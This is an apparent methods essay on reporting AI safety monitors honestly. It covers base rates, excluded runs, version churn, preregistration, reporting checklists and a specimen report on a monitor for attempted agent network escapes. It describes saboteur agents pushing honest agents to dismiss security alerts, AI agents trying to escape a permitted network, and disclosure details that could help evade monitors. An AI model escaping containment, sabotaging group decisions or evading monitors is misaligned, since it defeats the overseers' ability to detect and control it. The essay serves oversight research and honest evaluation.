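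The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is misleading when it is computed only on dangerous runs. Suppose 1% of runs are dangerous, and one monitor gives every run a probability of 1% while another gives every run 90%. On the dangerous runs alone, the first has a penalty of 0.98 and the second 0.01. Over all runs, the average penalties are 0.01 and 0.80. A detection rate reported on its own is misleading in the same way, because it leaves out the safe runs.

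### Missing runs, quiet time and unpublished failures

Runs often drop out of a report for reasons that sound technical, like the breakdowns excluded because of a faulty sensor. If a monitor catches 12 of 20 dangerous runs, misses three and crashes on the other five, a developer who counts only "completed runs" can report a detection rate of 80% instead of 60%.

Leaving out quiet time has an even larger effect. If a report on the random detector covers only the five days before each of the ten breakdowns, those 50 days contain about 2.5 alarms, all of them hits. Precision then appears to be 100% instead of the true 5%.

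Counting idle time can also make a false alarm rate misleadingly low. A monitor that raises 20 false alarms in 100 hours of agent activity has a rate of 0.2 per hour. If the developer includes another 900 hours in which no agent was running, the rate falls to 0.02 per hour.

Unpublished failures distort the literature even if each published paper is complete. Suppose 100 teams each test one detector on ten breakdowns, with a window fixed in advance. Ten detectors really catch 50% of events, and the other 90 have no skill. About six of the good detectors and four of those with no skill will reach significance. If only these successes are published, about 40% of the published detectors have no skill, though no author has done anything wrong.

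AI companies can also report selectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that some companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. It also describes reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on. Such a model may look less dangerous than it would be once users bypass the safeguards.

### A negative result reported plainly

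*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) is a good example of how to report a warning sign that doesn't work. They studied groups of AI agents, usually 12, that repeatedly decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. In many runs, some of the agents were saboteurs that always voted to dismiss. Magistrali and Shani call a group captured when at least 75% of its honest agents choose to dismiss for three rounds in a row.

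An analysis of 84 runs, 18 with captures and 66 controls, tested whether the ecologists' two signs, variance and autocorrelation, rose before a capture. The AUROC was 0.58 for each sign and 0.60 for both combined. With false alarms limited to 10% of control windows, the variance alarm preceded only one of the 18 captures. Random alarms on 10% of windows would have preceded about two.

Magistrali and Shani label the analysis retrospective and exploratory, and write that it "does not establish a useful early-warning system." They also state how many windows they used and that captures without saboteurs counted as events. A less careful author could have reported that all three AUROCs were above chance and omitted that the alarm caught only one capture in 18. The exact 95% interval for that result runs from 0.1% to 27%, so the alarm might be slightly useful, but it is very unlikely to catch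 a third of captures.

Magistrali and Shani treat their successes in the same way. Before running the attacks, they recorded forecasts of how often the honest agents would dismiss the alert, along with the scoring rule. All three main forecasts passed, but Magistrali and Shani point out that a constant guess of 65% would have passed too, and that 8 of 12 results in a larger set of tests fell below the predicted range. One weakness is that the failed warning sign appears only in an appendix, where someone looking for evidence on early warning could easily miss it.

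### What to include

A complete report lets a reader repeat the calculations and judge how much choice the author had. It should contain the following.

1. Every rule, including the definition of the event, the alarm window, the credit rule and the threshold, with the date on which the team fixed it and the name of somebody outside the team who can confirm that date.
2. Everything the team tried before that date, including versions, seeds, thresholds, windows and definitions. If nobody kept count, the report should say so and give a rough number.
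3. All events and all alarms, including alarms that came too early or too late.
4. Every exclusion, with the reason, the date of the decision, and the result if the excluded cases count.
5. The unit of counting, the number of units monitored, and how many of the events were independent.
6. An interval for each rate.
7. The number of events that random alarms and a simple rule would have caught with the same alarm fraction or the same number of flagged runs.
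8. Results for somewhat shorter and longer windows and for slightly different thresholds.
9. Failures, including missed targets, unsuccessful earlier tests, and kinds of event that the test could not cover.

A list of the times of all events and alarms is the most useful single item, because an outsider can use it to recompute the results for any window. The list can't show how many versions the team discarded, which has to come from notes made at the time.

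Results for windows of similar length help readers spot a window that the author fitted to the data. If a detector catches eight of ten events with a 60-minute window and seven with a 50-minute window, the exact length matters little. If it catches only three with the 50-minute window, five of its eight detections depend on the extra ten minutes, and the author should explain why 60 minutes was the right choice.

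### How existing guidance compares

Medical researchers already use checklists of this kind, such as STARD 2015 for studies of diagnostic tests. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, STARD covers how the test and the reference standard are defined and timed, and how patients flow through the study. A diagram of patient flow makes it harder to drop inconvenient cases unnoticed. The EQUATOR Network, which publishes such checklists, asks authors to explain any item they leave out, which is a good rule for detector reports too.

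*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, published in September 2025, adapts the STARD checklist for AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues developed it with more than 240 people. It adds or changes 18 items and asks authors to describe their datasets, the AI test and how they evaluated it. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol, fills in the checklist in advance and leaves the items about results for the later paper. Teams that test monitors could do the same.

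These checklists suit a test that gives one result per patient. A monitor may raise many alarms during one run, so its developer must also report the rule for crediting an alarm, any silent period after an alarm, and the monitored time. Checklists work only if people use them. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, say guidelines can make reports more complete, especially where researchers know them well.

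For AI models, the closest equivalent is STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts. It applies to benchmarks that test whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Under the standard, a report should give the number of runs, measures of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. It should also state which results would have proved its conclusions wrong, whether the authors registered these in advance, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation.

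Most of these requirements apply equally to monitors, but STREAM's summary checklist doesn't mention base rates, false alarms or lead times, because a knowledge benchmark has none. The incentive to omit results is also reversed, because a developer who wants a model to look safe benefits from a low score on a dangerous-capability test. That developer might leave out the model's best runs, while one who wants a monitor to look good would leave out its worst runs.

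Other researchers want common standards for AI evaluations in general. *EvalCards* (2025) reviews the shortcomings of current reports and proposes a standard card. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call for standards like those for clinical trials, partly because a good average can hide failures for particular groups of users. Similarly, a monitor's overall detection rate can hide a kind of attack that the monitor always misses.

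### What preregistration adds

A reporting checklist sets out what authors should disclose at the end of a study. With *preregistration*, they deposit a dated plan before they see the results, so readers can compare the plan with the report. Readers can also use a public registry to find unpublished tests. If a company registers 20 tests and reports one, readers know that 19 are missing.

Magistrali and Shani stored their forecasts in their own project archive and disclose that they did not register them externally. This is better than keeping no record, but readers have to trust the researchers about the dates, which would not be necessary if an outside registry had recorded the forecasts.

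Registration can't make a vague plan precise. A registered plan to test "whether alarms precede incidents" still leaves open the window, the threshold and the definition of an incident. A team that registers its plan can still explore the data, as long as it labels unplanned findings as exploratory.

### Cost, secrecy and changing threats

One objection is that complete reports take too much time. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies produce model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams working under pressure. They think a reporting standard saves effort because teams no longer have to decide what to include, and they provide a three-page template.

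For a monitor, software can record most of the required information automatically, including alarms, thresholds, versions and monitored time. Finding missed events takes more work, because people may have to review tens of thousands of unflagged runs. A small team may not have the resources for this, but it can still write "we did not measure the detection rate on real traffic" so that readers don't assume it did.

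Disclosure can also help attackers avoid detection by revealing the threshold, the exact signs that raise an alarm, or the kinds of attack that the monitor misses. McCaslin and colleagues face a similar problem with biological tests. They suggest that developers withhold sensitive details from the public, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that party in the report.

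This works well for monitors, because readers can check most claims without the sensitive details. The number of versions tried, the overall detection rate and the false-alarm rate reveal little about how to evade a monitor. The company can share the results for each kind of attack with the third party alone. To prove that it didn't change a secret rule, it can publish a *hash* of the file containing the rule, a short code computed from the file that would come out differently if anyone altered it.

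Some secrecy reduces what the public can learn. If the monitor misses every attack of one kind, the public report may show only a moderate overall rate. Readers then depend on the third party to judge whether the gap is acceptable, so the third party should at least state whether it found a serious weakness.

Threats change, so a company that discovers a new way for agents to escape should improve its monitor without waiting for a six-month test to end. It can close the old version's record on the day of the change and start another for the new version. If it has the resources, it can also keep the old version running silently on the same traffic to test directly whether the new one is better.

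A complete report has to include the record of every version of the monitor. A team that releases a new version after each miss, and reports only the current version's record, will never have a miss to report. Suppose the first version catches three attacks and misses the fourth, so the team updates it. The second version catches two and misses the third, so the team updates it again. The third version has caught both of the attacks since then. The team would report two out of two, although the monitor has caught seven of nine attacks across all versions.

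### A specimen report

An invented company tests a monitor that should warn when one of its AI agents is about to contact a computer outside its permitted network. The company could advertise the result in one line:

> Our monitor caught 12 of 13 attempted network escapes, with up to 95 minutes' warning.

The complete report on the same test reads as follows.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Event and onset | an agent tries to contact a computer outside its permitted network; the onset is the first attempt in the firewall's log |
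| Purpose of the alarm | software stops the run, which takes up to one minute |
| Alarm window and credit rule | the run's first alarm must come 1 to 60 minutes before the onset |
| Dates | an outside auditor received the rules and the monitor on March 1; the test ran from March 8 to June 5 without changes |
| Tried beforehand | four versions at nine thresholds each, on older data with 11 attempts; the chosen combination caught 8 of the 11 |
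| Conduct of the test | nobody saw the alarms, and the firewall blocked every attempt |
| Units | 200,000 runs, of which the monitor could read 170,000 |
| Events | 16 attempts, each in a different run and on a different task |
| Lead times | 95, 48, 25, 18, 12, 6, 3, −2, −5, −9, −20 and −40 minutes; no alarm in four runs |
| Exclusions | none; three of the four runs without an alarm were runs that the monitor could not read, and without them the result would be 6 of 13 |
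| Detection rate | 6 of 16, or 38% (95% interval 15% to 65%) |
| False alarms | 1,240 of the 169,987 safe runs that the monitor read, or 0.73% (95% interval 0.69% to 0.77%) |
| Flagged runs | 1,252, of which 12 contained an attempt and 6 had an alarm in time |
| Random alarms | would catch about 0.1 of the 16 attempts |
| Simple rule | flagging the same number of runs, those with the most refused file requests, catches 4 of 16 |
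| Other windows | 5 of 16 with 1 to 30 minutes; 7 of 16 with 1 to 120 minutes; 12 of 16 if an alarm at any time counts |
| Failures | the monitor missed both targets set on March 1, a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%; the test could not cover attempts that the firewall does not log |

Every number in the advertisement is correct. To get 12 out of 13, the company counted an alarm at any point in the run and dropped the three attempts that the monitor couldn't read. The 95 minutes come from an alarm that was too early to count under the rules. Half of the 12 alarms came after the attempt or less than five minutes before it.

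The monitor is clearly better than random alarms, but the evidence that it beats the simple rule is weak. Both caught three of the attempts, the monitor alone caught another three, and the rule alone caught one. If the two were equally good, the monitor would do at least this well 31% of the time. If a customer let the software stop every flagged run, it would interrupt about 209 runs for each attempt it stopped in time.
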